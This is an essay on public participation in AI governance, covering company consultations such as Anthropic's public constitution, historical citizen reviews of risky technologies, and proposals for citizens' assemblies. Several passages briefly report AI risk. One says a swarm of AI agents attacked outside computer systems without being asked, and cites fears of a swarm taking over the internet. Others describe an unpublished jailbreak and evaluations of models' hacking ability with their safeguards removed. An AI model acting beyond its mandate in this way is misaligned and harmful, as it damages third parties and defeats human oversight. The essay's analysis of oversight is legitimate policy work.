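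The Collective Intelligence Project removed statements that were hateful, irrelevant, duplicated or technically infeasible, or that were about the product's capabilities instead of its values. This and other cleaning left 275 statements. One discarded statement proposed keeping AI from people with criminal records, which may have been a bad idea but was about who should have access to AI. Anthropic accepts that reasonable people could disagree with its choices.

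To choose among the rest, Anthropic used a score that protects minorities. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups, A and B, according to how they voted. The score of a statement is

P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees. Suppose 90% of group A and 80% of group B agree. The statement scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If 99% of group A but only 30% of group B agree, it scores about 0.3, even if group A is so large that nearly everyone agrees overall.

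The cut-off was 0.723, so both statements would have failed, the first very narrowly. Anthropic arrived at this number by taking the highest-scoring statements until they contained 95 distinct ideas, as many as its own constitution had, because it wanted a list similar to one that already worked in training. This was sensible for an experiment, but it meant that the number of ideas in the company's document determined how much of the public's writing was included.

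The finished list had 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's version, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*. About half of the ideas appeared in both. The public put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility, including for people with disabilities, and wrote more about what a chatbot should do than about what it should avoid. Some principles are too vague to give much guidance, such as choosing the "least scary" response.

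Anthropic then trained two small models that differed only in which list they followed. Both scored about 72% on a test of general knowledge and about 85% on school mathematics. Raters found them about equally helpful, and the one trained on the company's list at most slightly more harmless. The model trained on the public's list showed less stereotyping in all nine categories that Anthropic tested, especially disability. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained at length why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer. Members of the public seem able to write rules for how a chatbot should behave that work about as well as the company's.

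The models were for research, so little of their work reached the public, though Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one of the public's clauses in training a model it deployed. They place the exercise at about level 1. It could have reached level 2 if Anthropic had set rules beforehand for editing, accepting or rejecting the public's statements, and level 3 if it had promised to adopt the result.

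### OpenAI asks about risks

In June 2023, OpenAI took part in a similar exercise, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023). About 1,000 Americans compared endings to a sentence about what they wanted to ensure in making AI safe. The organisers chose the sentence and wrote 92 of the 136 endings, but participants wrote the five most popular ones.

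The report calls OpenAI a "committed audience", meaning that it agreed to meet some of the participants and to consider and respond to the findings. It did not agree to carry out anything the participants wanted.

The organisers had hoped to learn which risks companies should test for, but participants cared more about who would oversee AI, and how. Oversight, public understanding and governance ranked above every specific risk, while worry about overbearing regulation came last. Some participants also wanted companies to check for harm after release, "not just before", a demand that ranked 33rd out of 136. The moderators did limit how far participants could widen the question. They removed a statement that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all, because they did not think anybody could act on it.

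In its reply, OpenAI agreed that overreliance on AI, the participants' top concern, needed better tests. Otherwise it mostly listed work it was already doing and promised research in line with the recommendations, without naming anything it would change. This response was also level 1, and it gave the participants less than Anthropic's participants got.

### The Democratic Inputs grants and what came after

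In May 2023 OpenAI had also started a programme to find better ways to consult the public. *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) offered ten grants of $100,000 to teams that would each test a democratic process on at least 500 people and report by October. The teams could take a question from OpenAI's list, such as when an assistant should give medical advice, or write their own, but the programme covered only how models behave. OpenAI said it set this limit because it could change a model's behaviour as the public recommended and compare the two versions. It added that the results were not binding, "at least for now".

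In the same announcement, OpenAI says that decisions about deploying the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight", but the experiments it funded were not about those decisions.

Nearly 1,000 teams applied, and a committee of OpenAI employees and outside experts picked ten. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) lists what the teams learned. Many found that opinions changed often, sometimes from one day to the next. People recruited online tended to be more optimistic about AI. One team held discussions in the Philippines and found that speech recognition software worked poorly for Tagalog and other local languages.

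Another team produced guidelines, including some on vaccine information, that more than 72% of Democrats, independents and Republicans alike supported. But in every session, a few people felt strongly that it was wrong to restrict an assistant's answers on certain questions, and majority voting produced results they strongly disagreed with.

These findings are useful to anyone who wants to run a consultation, but by themselves the grants arguably moved none of OpenAI's decisions above level 0. The grants did lead OpenAI to form a "Collective Alignment" team to feed public input into its models.

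OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published in August, studied what people thought of the company's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to difficult prompts. OpenAI selected the prompts, and participants did not review the Model Spec. An AI model used the document to rank the same answers, and its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned politics, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience.

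OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided what to change. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), they clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience. Participants had supported erotica for consenting adults and more closely tailored political content, but the reviewers adopted neither.

OpenAI had a fair reason to be wary of tailored political content. Someone judging one persuasive message can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million different ones. But the company could have explained this to the participants and asked them again, and it says it did not check its final proposals with them directly. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with more authority, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

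OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that various kinds of public feedback have led to many changes since 2024, and that a broad group from across the company approves the final text. This keeps the public at level 1, but OpenAI did change the wording of a document that governs products in daily use.

### Meta's forums and Anthropic's "hard questions"

Meta's community forums have involved more people and more discussion. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going public* (2023) describes a 2022 pilot, run with Stanford University, in which several thousand people from more than 30 countries discussed proposals for reducing bullying and harassment on Meta's services. One adviser thought the participants could have had more power over the outcome.

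Meta later used the same method for AI. In 2023 about 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States considered how chatbots should behave, and a later forum dealt with AI agents. Meta was publishing the weights of its Llama models during those years, but neither forum was about them.

Meta intends the forums to be representative, and participants have time to discuss the subject before they answer, so their opinions are probably better informed than the quick rankings OpenAI collected. The results are no more binding, however. They only inform Meta's policies and products, so Ovadya and colleagues put the forums at level 1 as well. Outsiders also have trouble telling whether a forum changed a product or its participants agreed with something Meta already planned.

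In July 2026, eight days after Fable 5 came back online, Anthropic asked people to send in their hardest questions about AI (*Inviting hard questions*, 2026). The invitation followed surveys such as the Public Record and let the public choose the questions. One of Anthropic's examples is "Who decides the rules for AI?" The company promises to report publicly what it is doing about the questions and to be clear about where it might fall short.

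A hospital that Anthropic left out of Project Glasswing could use this to ask why, but it would have no right to a different decision, because Anthropic chooses what to do about each question. This is closer to level 0 than to level 1, because nobody draws a representative sample or takes a vote. A public record of promises would still be useful, since journalists and customers could check it.

### The US government asks about open weights

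None of these companies asked the public whether to release a model, though the American government came closer to doing so. In October 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to consult on models whose weights are widely available and to recommend a policy. In February 2024 one of the department's agencies, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), asked for written comments on the risks and benefits of publishing weights and on what the government should do. People had about a month to reply.

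The NTIA received more than 300 comments from companies, including Meta and OpenAI, and from researchers, trade associations, campaign groups and individuals. Most of the comments favoured keeping open models available.

In its report that July, the NTIA recommended that the government not restrict open weights for the time being. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule out needing them in the future. It advised the government to collect evidence about the risks, decide what would count as a warning sign, and keep the ability to act.

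The government did not restrict open weights. When the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, it exempted weights that anyone could download. The Trump administration dropped that rule in May and, in its July AI Action Plan, encouraged companies to publish open models. Government testers have since done the kind of monitoring the NTIA had in mind by examining some open models, including Kimi K3.

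It is hard to say how much of this the consultation caused. Trump had revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, and his plan favoured open weights because American models could become a standard for the rest of the world. The commenters may have helped to prevent restrictions in 2024, but nobody knows whether the Biden administration would have imposed any without their comments.

The NTIA's consultation also did little to involve the wider public. Ovadya and colleagues count a process as democratic only if participants have some form of equality at an essential stage. A request for written comments meets that test poorly, because a company can pay lawyers to write 30 pages while a nurse probably never hears that she could comment. By that standard, the consultation was at level 1 at best. But people could read the NTIA's recommendations and the reasons for them, whereas the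 framework under Executive Order 14409 is secret.

### Are the companies practising or pretending?

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, argues that OpenAI's programme looks like market research presented as a public good. It objects that participants could only advise and that the experiments were not connected to OpenAI's decisions about release. It also doubts that Anthropic's participants knew enough about language models, citing statements such as "AI should be more convenient".

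The criticism that these exercises are market research is only partly fair. Knowing which answers people prefer helps a company sell a chatbot, but the same study can also be useful to the public. Anthropic's model with less stereotyping is an example. The complaint about release is harder to answer because it is true of every company exercise described here.

Consultation could give a company legitimacy for decisions it never consulted anyone about. Suppose a developer consults 1,000 people about its chatbot's manners, then publishes the weights of a model very good at hacking. If it calls itself democratic, people may assume the public had a say in the release. OpenAI was careful about this in 2023, when it said its programme should complement government regulation, not replace it.

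The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, studied why companies consult the public so little. Between spring 2022 and the following winter, before most of these exercises, its researchers interviewed nine people who worked on public participation at AI companies and three outside experts. One expert said the consultation technology companies did was "window dressing" or a way to improve a product. An employee, discussing the public's role at one company, said even the staff who studied the subject didn't "participate meaningfully", because they could only give vague recommendations.

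The interviewees described several obstacles:

- Consultation takes time and money, and product teams earn their rewards by launching products.
- The people who organise it often work far from the people who build the models.
- Shareholders have little reason to pay for it.
- Companies rarely publish what they tried, partly for fear of criticism, so others can't learn from it.

Some of the staff were so worried about using people's goodwill just for show that they wondered whether it would be better not to consult at all.

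They also thought general-purpose models were especially hard to consult on. A patient can say what she wants from a medical device because she knows what it is for, but it is much less clear what to ask her about a model that could write a poem, diagnose a rash or attack a bank. This may help explain why companies ask about particular chatbot answers, which anyone can read and judge.

Twelve interviews are too few to describe the whole industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since published their methods and data. But companies racing a rival to launch a model still have an incentive not to consult the public, because doing so takes time.

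Ovadya and colleagues, some of whom work at Meta, defend starting small because companies, organisers and the public all need practice, and taking on too much at once can backfire. The early exercises support this argument. Making the garbled statements from Anthropic's pilot binding would have helped nobody, and a binding vote makes little sense if people change their minds the next day. Ovadya and colleagues also intend their scale to expose organisations that claim to be more democratic than they are.

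This was a good argument in 2023, but it gets weaker each year the companies stay at level 1. If they were practising for something, they would probably have handed over at least one small decision by now, perhaps for a limited time. For example, OpenAI could have promised to adopt whatever its participants concluded about one narrow rule in the Model Spec, unless their conclusion was illegal or impossible to carry out.

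The need for practice also doesn't explain why the companies avoided the subject of release. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for deciding democratically is strongest when a decision affects outsiders who can't easily opt out, and its effects are large enough to justify the cost of asking them. They give the example of deciding which safety thresholds a model must meet before release.

A company could ask the public about release without giving up any power, since it could treat the answers as advice, as it does now. OpenAI could have added a question to its 2023 list: before publishing a model's weights, how sure should a developer be that the model can't help someone start a pandemic?

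## What happened when citizens judged earlier risky technologies?

In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked nine residents whether Harvard should be free to do genetic research that might make the neighbours ill if something escaped. In 2003 Britain consulted many more people about genetically modified crops. In 2011 a board of American experts advised on whether journals should publish experiments that made a deadly flu virus spread more easily. The flu case is the closest to releasing a model's weights, since nobody can recall a published method, but it is the only one of the three in which the public had no part.

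### Asilomar and the Cambridge review board

Recombinant DNA is made by joining DNA from one organism to DNA from another. In 1971 a biologist dropped a plan to combine a virus that causes tumours in some animals with a common gut bacterium, after a colleague objected. Molecular biologists voluntarily stopped some of the riskier work in 1974. In February 1975 about 150 of them met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed on how to resume it, as Fredrickson (1991) recounts in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*.

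In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on that agreement. The guidelines graded laboratories from P1 to P4, the most secure. According to *Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977), an article in a left-wing science magazine, most of the people who wrote the guidelines already used the technique or planned to.

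Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research, but its classified ad in a local paper for a public meeting about the construction didn't mention recombinant DNA. Then a weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover, and Mayor Alfred Vellucci called public hearings. Science for the People's *Current Opinion* reports that the city council voted 5 to 4 to halt P3 and P4 experiments for three months, and later extended the halt by three months.

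The council also asked the city manager, James Sullivan, to set up a review board. In a letter to the City of Cambridge's council (1976), he explained that if he mixed supporters, opponents and neutral citizens, the two camps would fight over the neutrals. He also decided against a panel of scientists, because they were the ones who disagreed, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones without a settled view. So he picked residents from different occupations and parts of the city, including a nun who worked at a Catholic hospital, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a public health nurse and a doctor who specialised in infectious diseases. The chairman, the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

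Sullivan gave the board two months, but it took more than four. Its members heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. They unanimously concluded that the research could proceed under tighter rules than the NIH's. The Crimson calls the rules "only slightly more stringent", while Park and Thacher call them significantly stricter.

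The council passed them into law by 9 votes to 0 on 7 February 1977, after Vellucci's attempt at a complete ban had failed. Under the City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977), laboratories had to:

- write a safety manual and train their staff;
- include a community representative on their own safety committees;
- test whether the altered bacteria resisted common antibiotics;
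- try to detect whether the bacteria had survived in workers' intestines.

The city banned the most dangerous class of experiments and set up a permanent committee to oversee the rest. The city could fine a laboratory $200 a day or close it.

Some scientists were furious. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), complained that Cambridge forbade work the NIH allowed. Walter Gilbert of Harvard feared delays at home and took gene-cloning experiments to a British biological warfare laboratory. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) shows that companies reacted differently. When Biogen, which Gilbert had helped to found, looked for an American site in 1980, one of its executives reasoned that Cambridge had already fought over the issue, while nobody knew what the neighbouring towns would do. Another company, the Genetics Institute, tried Somerville,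 where 200 residents turned up to question it and the city refused it a permit. It then met organised opposition in Boston and settled in Cambridge in 1982.

By 2024 ninety communities around Boston had their own rules on recombinant DNA, and the area had the densest cluster of biotechnology companies in the world. The rules weren't the main reason for this, since the companies badly wanted to be near Harvard and MIT. But Cambridge shows that rules written by amateurs don't always drive an industry away.

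### Did the board judge well?

Two Harvard biologists who disagreed about recombinant DNA research, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, were both impressed by the board that allowed it. Wald told The Harvard Crimson that the board had educated itself successfully and "exercised sober judgement". Their opinions are better evidence that the board judged well than the outcome is. Scientists became less worried about recombinant DNA over the following years, which makes the decision look good now, but the board could have made the same decision by chance.

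Some local scientists and technicians opposed the laboratory, so when Harvard's experts said an accident was almost inconceivable, the board could ask other experts whether that was true. A citizens' panel can't count on having that help. Park and Thacher also point out that the selection worked because this city manager wanted independent people. A different manager could have used the same procedure to pick nine people friendly to Harvard.

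Sullivan had asked the board only about public health in the city, and the board said the wider ethical questions were beyond its task. George Church, a Harvard geneticist who worked with Gilbert at the time, thinks people in the debate "completely ignored" bioterrorism and worried almost entirely about accidents. Those at Asilomar may have overlooked it too. Cobb (2025), in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*, notes that Meselson, who campaigned against biological weapons, was not there to raise the subject.

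But the board also wrote that the value of knowledge could not justify exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks". It did not say how a city could find out whether its citizens were willing. Britain later tried asking as many of its citizens as possible.

### "GM Nation?"

Scientists alter the genes of genetically modified (GM) crops, for example so that the plants survive a weedkiller. By 2002 British protesters had attacked fields where the government was testing GM crops, and the "mad cow" disease crisis of the 1990s had left many people sceptical of official reassurance about food. On the advice of one of its commissions, the government sponsored a public debate about GM crops, a review of the science and a study of the economics.

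The debate, called "GM Nation?", ran for six weeks in June and July 2003. More than 600 meetings were open to anyone, and about 20,000 people came. The organisers also received 36,553 completed questionnaires. Because they expected the meetings to attract people with strong opinions, they recruited another 77 people to reflect a cross-section of the population. These 77 met in ten small groups, spent two weeks researching the subject and keeping diaries, and then met again.

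People already involved in the issue were much more hostile to GM crops than the 77, who were more open-minded and wanted to know more, but were still very cautious. The 77 seemed to grow more hostile as they learned, whereas the Swiss residents who deliberated about AI moved the other way. Neither British group's views show how many people in Britain opposed GM food, but the debate's official evaluators also put the organisers' questions to a representative sample. GMWatch's *Debates on GM criticised* reports that 36% were opposed, 13% in favour and 39% undecided. Yet a Conservative spokesman told Parliament in March 2004 that the debate had shown 90% of the public opposed growing the crops commercially.

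Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, who evaluated the UK's public debate on GM crops, report in *Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (2005) that participants enjoyed the main national meetings and mostly thought them fair and competently run. But the participants were unrepresentative, had too little time, and had only a minor influence on policy. The organisers were also slow to decide what the debate was for, and gave the evaluators a list of objectives only after some prompting, when the first workshop had already taken place. A parliamentary committee thought the debate worthwhile but "an opportunity missed", according to UK Parliament's *GM Crops in the UK* (2004).

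On 9 March 2004, the environment secretary, Margaret Beckett, announced that the government would oppose GM beet and oilseed rape and accept one type of GM maize, with conditions. The decision followed farm trials in which fields of the GM beet and rape had fewer weeds, and so fewer insects and seeds for birds to eat, while fields of the GM maize had more. The public debate had found little support for growing any GM crop soon. Hansard (2004), the record of Parliament, shows that when the Conservative spokesman asked what the point of the debate had been, Beckett replied that nobody had intended a referendum. That was true, but the government had promised to listen without saying how much the public's answers would count, and participants suspected at the time that they would count for little.

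The public had more power as shoppers. British retailers were keeping GM ingredients out of their own-brand foods, and the government's economists expected this and public hostility to limit any profit from the crops. *Cautious OK to GM maize but company pulls out*, in Liability Risk and Insurance, reports that the company behind the maize pulled out despite the approval. Shoppers can refuse a product they dislike, but refusing to use an open-weight model doesn't protect them if criminals use it to attack their hospital.

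### The H5N1 papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by January 2012 it had killed 340 of the 577 people with laboratory-confirmed infections. The true death rate may be much lower, because doctors probably missed mild cases, though researchers disagree about how many. Everyone else had been protected because the virus did not spread steadily from person to person.

In 2011 two research teams, both with American government funding, altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers most often use in place of people. Ron Fouchier led the team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one in Wisconsin. They sent their papers to *Science* and *Nature*, whose editors asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity for advice. The board had seats for 25 voting experts and for non-voting officials from 15 federal agencies.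 *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* says there was no precedent for withholding the results of approved, publicly funded research at that stage.

Health officials could use the list of mutations to look for dangerous strains in wild birds, and it might help with vaccines. But someone else could use it to make a weapon, or cause an accident by repeating the experiment in a careless laboratory. In December 2011 the board unanimously advised the journals to leave out the details needed to repeat the work, because it thought the potential harm exceeded the benefits, as *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* describes. The plan was much like vetted access to an AI model, since approved researchers would still get the full version, according to *A bio-objects approach to biosecurity*.

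In January, 39 flu researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days. The pause lasted a year, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*.

The board changed its advice on 30 March 2012, after reading revised papers and hearing more about the research. It now thought the papers would not immediately help anyone misuse the virus, and that knowing about the mutations could help countries watching for an outbreak. Officials had also failed to find a workable way to share the details with only some researchers. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

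Experts can reasonably change their minds when they get new evidence. But the March advice, unlike the December advice, could not be reversed once the journals had acted on it. The March vote was twelve to six, exactly two-thirds in favor. If the board had needed three-quarters to approve an irreversible step, Fouchier's details would have stayed unpublished.

The board had no seats for ordinary citizens or for the people most exposed to the virus, many of whom lived in Indonesia, Egypt and Vietnam. The board's chair said that the United States did not mean to dominate a global issue, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, but the advice still came from an American board. Its members may well have understood the virology better than any citizens' panel would. But a poultry farmer near Jakarta had as good a claim as they did to be heard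 on whether the danger was worth accepting.

The board also became involved very late, after the experiments were finished and Fouchier had described his result at a conference in September. By then, it could only try to limit who learned how to reproduce that result, whereas the Cambridge residents could still prevent the danger because they reviewed a laboratory before it opened.

### What made the difference

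| | Cambridge | "GM Nation?" | H5N1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Nine residents, chosen by an official | About 20,000 volunteers and 77 recruits | Experts on a federal board |
| Competence | 75 hours of testimony from both sides | Often a single meeting; two weeks of study for the 77 | Professional knowledge |
| Speed | Over four months | Six weeks, then eight months until the decision | About six months, including the reversal |
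| Resemblance to the public | Varied, but hand-picked | Poor at the open meetings, better in the small groups | None intended |
| Effect | Became law | Minor | The journals withheld the details, then published them |
| Could anyone reverse the result? | Yes; the city revised its law in 1981 | Yes; the maize approval ran only until 2006 | Not after publication |

The nine-person board in Cambridge had far more effect than the 20,000 people who took part in Britain's "GM Nation?" debate. One reason is that the Cambridge council had not yet made its decision. Another is that Sullivan gave the board a question it could answer, about one class of laboratory in one city. "GM Nation?" invited people to discuss a whole technology, while the government was deciding about three crops based on their effects on weeds and insects in trial fields. A participant could have strong, sensible views on multinational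 companies but none on whether to grow GM beet, one of the three crops.

The most effective group was not a random sample either, so the cases don't directly show what a citizens' assembly chosen by lot would have done. They do suggest that a large turnout is a poor substitute for a representative one. The 77 recruits were a better guide to uncommitted opinion than the thousands who attended the public meetings, though 77 people are too few to measure it precisely.

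All of these groups were slow by the standards of AI. In 2026 the US government held up the broad launch of GPT-5.6 for 12 days, about enough time for the Cambridge board to meet three or four times. The earlier groups could take months because the work they were judging was on hold. Cambridge imposed a moratorium, British companies had agreed not to grow GM crops commercially until the farm trials were over, and the flu researchers paused their own work. A single AI developer can hold back a model while citizens study it, but its competitors will carry on.

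### Laboratories stay put and weights do not

On the night of the Cambridge vote, Councillor Barbara Ackermann, who had steered the board's proposals through the council, defended them partly by arguing that a ban would fail. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* quotes her as saying that scientists who couldn't do the research in their laboratories would do it "in their basements in Belmont", a nearby town. She was exaggerating, since a P3 laboratory would be hard to build in a basement. Gilbert did avoid the rules, but he had to go overseas and find a secure laboratory that would take him. Most of his colleagues stayed in Cambridge, where inspectors could visit them.

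Copying a model is much easier. The compressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro take up 1.4 terabytes. A fast commercial connection of 10 gigabits per second can send them to another continent in about 19 minutes, while a home connection of 100 megabits per second would take about 31 hours.

The location of the danger matters even more. If Cambridge banned an experiment and Belmont allowed it, people in Cambridge were still somewhat safer, because the laboratory was further from their drains. A city that banned publishing weights would give its residents almost no protection, because criminals could attack its hospital with weights published anywhere else.

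The H5N1 papers crossed borders, which makes them more like model weights than the Cambridge laboratory was. But a reader of Fouchier's paper still needed a sample of the virus, a suitable laboratory and years of training, and governments could control at least the first two. Someone who downloads weights gets a finished model that will do much of the skilled work, and can run it on rented chips if necessary.

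Governments keep some power over whatever can't easily move. Biogen accepted strict rules to be close to MIT, and AI companies likewise need data centres, engineers and customers, all of which are in some country. A country could therefore require a citizens' panel to approve the standards for models that companies build or host there, but it could not make another country do the same. Cambridge residents who thought the council had been reckless in 1977 could vote against it at the next election, whereas residents today have no vote in Beijing, where Moonshot decides whether to publish its next model.

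## How could the public take part in fast, secret and global decisions?

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, the US government barred foreigners from using it because of a jailbreak that nobody could safely publish, and users in every country lost access. A citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot that hears evidence and makes recommendations, could not have made that decision. Finding and briefing its members takes months, discussing a working attack with 100 strangers would risk leaking it, and the members would probably all have been American. But an assembly could have decided beforehand what justifies a shutdown and examined this one afterwards.

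### What citizens, experts and officials could each do

Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that citizens say in advance what they value and how much risk they will accept. This task suits an assembly because it calls for judgement about a society's purposes, which slow, careful discussion improves. Specialists would diagnose the problem when something goes wrong, because an assembly would be too slow, would lack the knowledge, and might leak dangerous details.

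Officials then choose the emergency response within bounds that an assembly helped set before the emergency. Afterwards, an assembly reviews whether the officials and experts kept to those bounds.

The post is an argument, not a report of a trial, and a made-up case shows how the parts might fit together. Suppose a country calls an assembly of 100 residents in January, months before anyone knows what the next model can do. After hearing from security experts and hospital technicians, the members agree on three rules, which parliament adopts:

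- Nobody may offer a model to everyone if a beginner could use it to break into more than one in ten ordinary hospital systems.
- If a release is irreversible, the evaluators must be confident that the rate is below one in ten. A best guess is not enough.
- In an emergency, officials may suspend a model for up to 14 days. They must treat citizens and foreigners alike, let hospitals keep using the model for repairs, and publish their reasons.

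In September a developer finishes a model that is very good at hacking and asks to publish its weights. Evaluators build 200 copies of typical hospital systems and have beginners attack them with the model's help. The beginners break into 2 of the copies with the model's safeguards on and 16 with them removed. Anyone could remove the safeguards if the weights were published.

Eight per cent is below the limit, but with only 200 systems tested, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 13%. The official therefore allows hosted access but refuses permission to publish the weights. If the evaluators had found the same 8% in 1,000 systems, the range would have been about 6.5% to 9.8%, and she could have approved both. She can decide in an afternoon because the assembly has already settled whom uncertainty should count against.

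Three weeks after the launch, somebody finds a jailbreak that lets beginners into 50 of the 200 systems. The official suspends the model that evening. The company fixes the fault in six days, but she keeps the model offline for another five while her ministry negotiates with the company about something else. The following spring, a new panel reads the file and finds that the suspension was justified but the last five days were not. A clinic that lost access could use that finding in court.

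The division of labour could fail in three ways. The evaluators decide what counts as an "ordinary" hospital system, and including more old scanners might raise the 8% to 20%, so the panel would need to be able to question that choice. A rule about hospitals would not cover a danger the assembly never considered, such as a model that is unusually good at blackmail, so the rules would need an expiry date. An official could keep declaring new emergencies unless parliament had to approve any suspension longer than 14 days.

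### Deciding in days

Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello to another tree. The 40 Swiss residents who deliberated about AI at EPFL also wrote that AI may be developing too fast for politics.

The public could take part through rules made in advance, or through a panel kept ready to meet. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, an essay that favours choosing decision-makers by lot, points to the European Citizens' Panels, in which about 2,000 randomly selected people from across the European Union have taken part. It argues that such panels can reconvene very quickly. Members who had already studied AI could perhaps meet online within a few days. But lobbyists would soon learn who they were, and after a few years among experts, members might think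 more like them than like their own neighbours. Replacing some members every few months would reduce both problems, though new members would need time to learn.

AI could also speed up consultation. In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* (2026), the political theorist Hélène Landemore proposes a three-stage plan. First, the largest AI companies would use their chatbots to ask people around the world what AI should and should never do, and AI models would turn the answers into a draft statement of principles. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, national and local assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could change or replace the draft.

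AI companies can reach people quickly. Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week in 2025. But collecting answers is only part of the job, and Landemore expects even the first draft to take months. Her plan could produce principles for later decisions, though it would be too slow to help an official who has to respond to a jailbreak that night.

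It would also give the companies a lot of influence over the result. Landemore cites an investigation by *The Economist* that compared 25 frontier models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's. A model that summarised millions of answers might make them sound more like its own. She suggests having several models work together, so that their disagreements are recorded, and reporting results by region. This would help, but a few companies would still control all the models, and people who don't use chatbots would be missing from the first stage.

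Landemore replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this. They did, but the US Constitution did not guarantee women the vote until more than 130 years after it was written. A temporary draft can last a long time if the people it suits have no reason to replace it.

### Deciding without publishing the secret

Citizens can have a say in how a jailbreak is handled without knowing how it works. The philosopher Cristina Lafont explains why in *A militant defence of democracy* (2020) by distinguishing two kinds of trust. People who know nothing about a technical question may still have good reason to think that an expert shares their goals, and Lafont considers trusting the expert in that case compatible with democracy. She objects to "politically blind" deference, in which people have no reason to expect the decision to fit their own interests and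 values.

She argues that experts could describe the hard choices in the COVID-19 pandemic, but citizens had to make them. By the same reasoning, evaluators could keep their hacking test secret as long as the public had set the standard it measures. The government could publish the rule, the score and the decision, and withhold only the test questions and the method of attack.

This works only if people can trust the evaluators. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, but bank supervisors work for the state. If an AI company picks its own evaluators and sets its own danger thresholds, a citizen has much less reason to think the evaluators are serving her goals.

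A panel that later reviews an official's decision can't judge whether she overreacted without knowing what she knew. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* proposes parallel juries, including one for safety, and an open record of every hearing. An open record would keep a jury honest, but it would also give criminals any jailbreak the jury had studied. A few jurors could instead read the secret file under an oath of confidentiality and tell the others whether it supports the official's account. The full record could become public once the flaw was fixed.

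None of this helps if a government keeps the rules themselves secret, as the US government has done with its framework for frontier models. Reviewers would then have nothing to compare the official's conduct with.

### The September 2026 calls to slow down

Another way to make time for the public is to slow AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

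Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to on its own, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. He added that slowing down would leave more time for public deliberation. Sam Altman agreed within hours and made the same promise about evaluators, and Elon Musk wrote, "Dario is right." But Musk, Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis did not help work out the details, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*

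Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors at the time and preparing to sell shares. A slowdown might protect its lead as well as the public. This is a reason for someone else to set the pace, even if Amodei is right about the danger.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. They had already argued in 2023, with Andrew Sorota, for picking citizens at random to help govern AI.

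Landemore and Tang's argument relies on a story from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag, which will feed them for days, only if all of them keep to their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes. They would all prefer the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will go after the hare. The stag represents frontier AI development that moves slowly enough to be safe, and the hare represents the lead that one company or country could gain by racing ahead.

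Suppose a company gets 4 if everyone slows down, 3 if it races, and 0 if it slows down while a rival races. If it has one rival, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average, where *p* is the probability that the rival also slows down. That is more than 3 only if *p* is above 75%. With five rivals who decide independently, the company must be about 94% sure of each one, since 0.94 to the fifth power is roughly 0.75. So companies that would all prefer to slow down together may still race because each has small doubts about the others.

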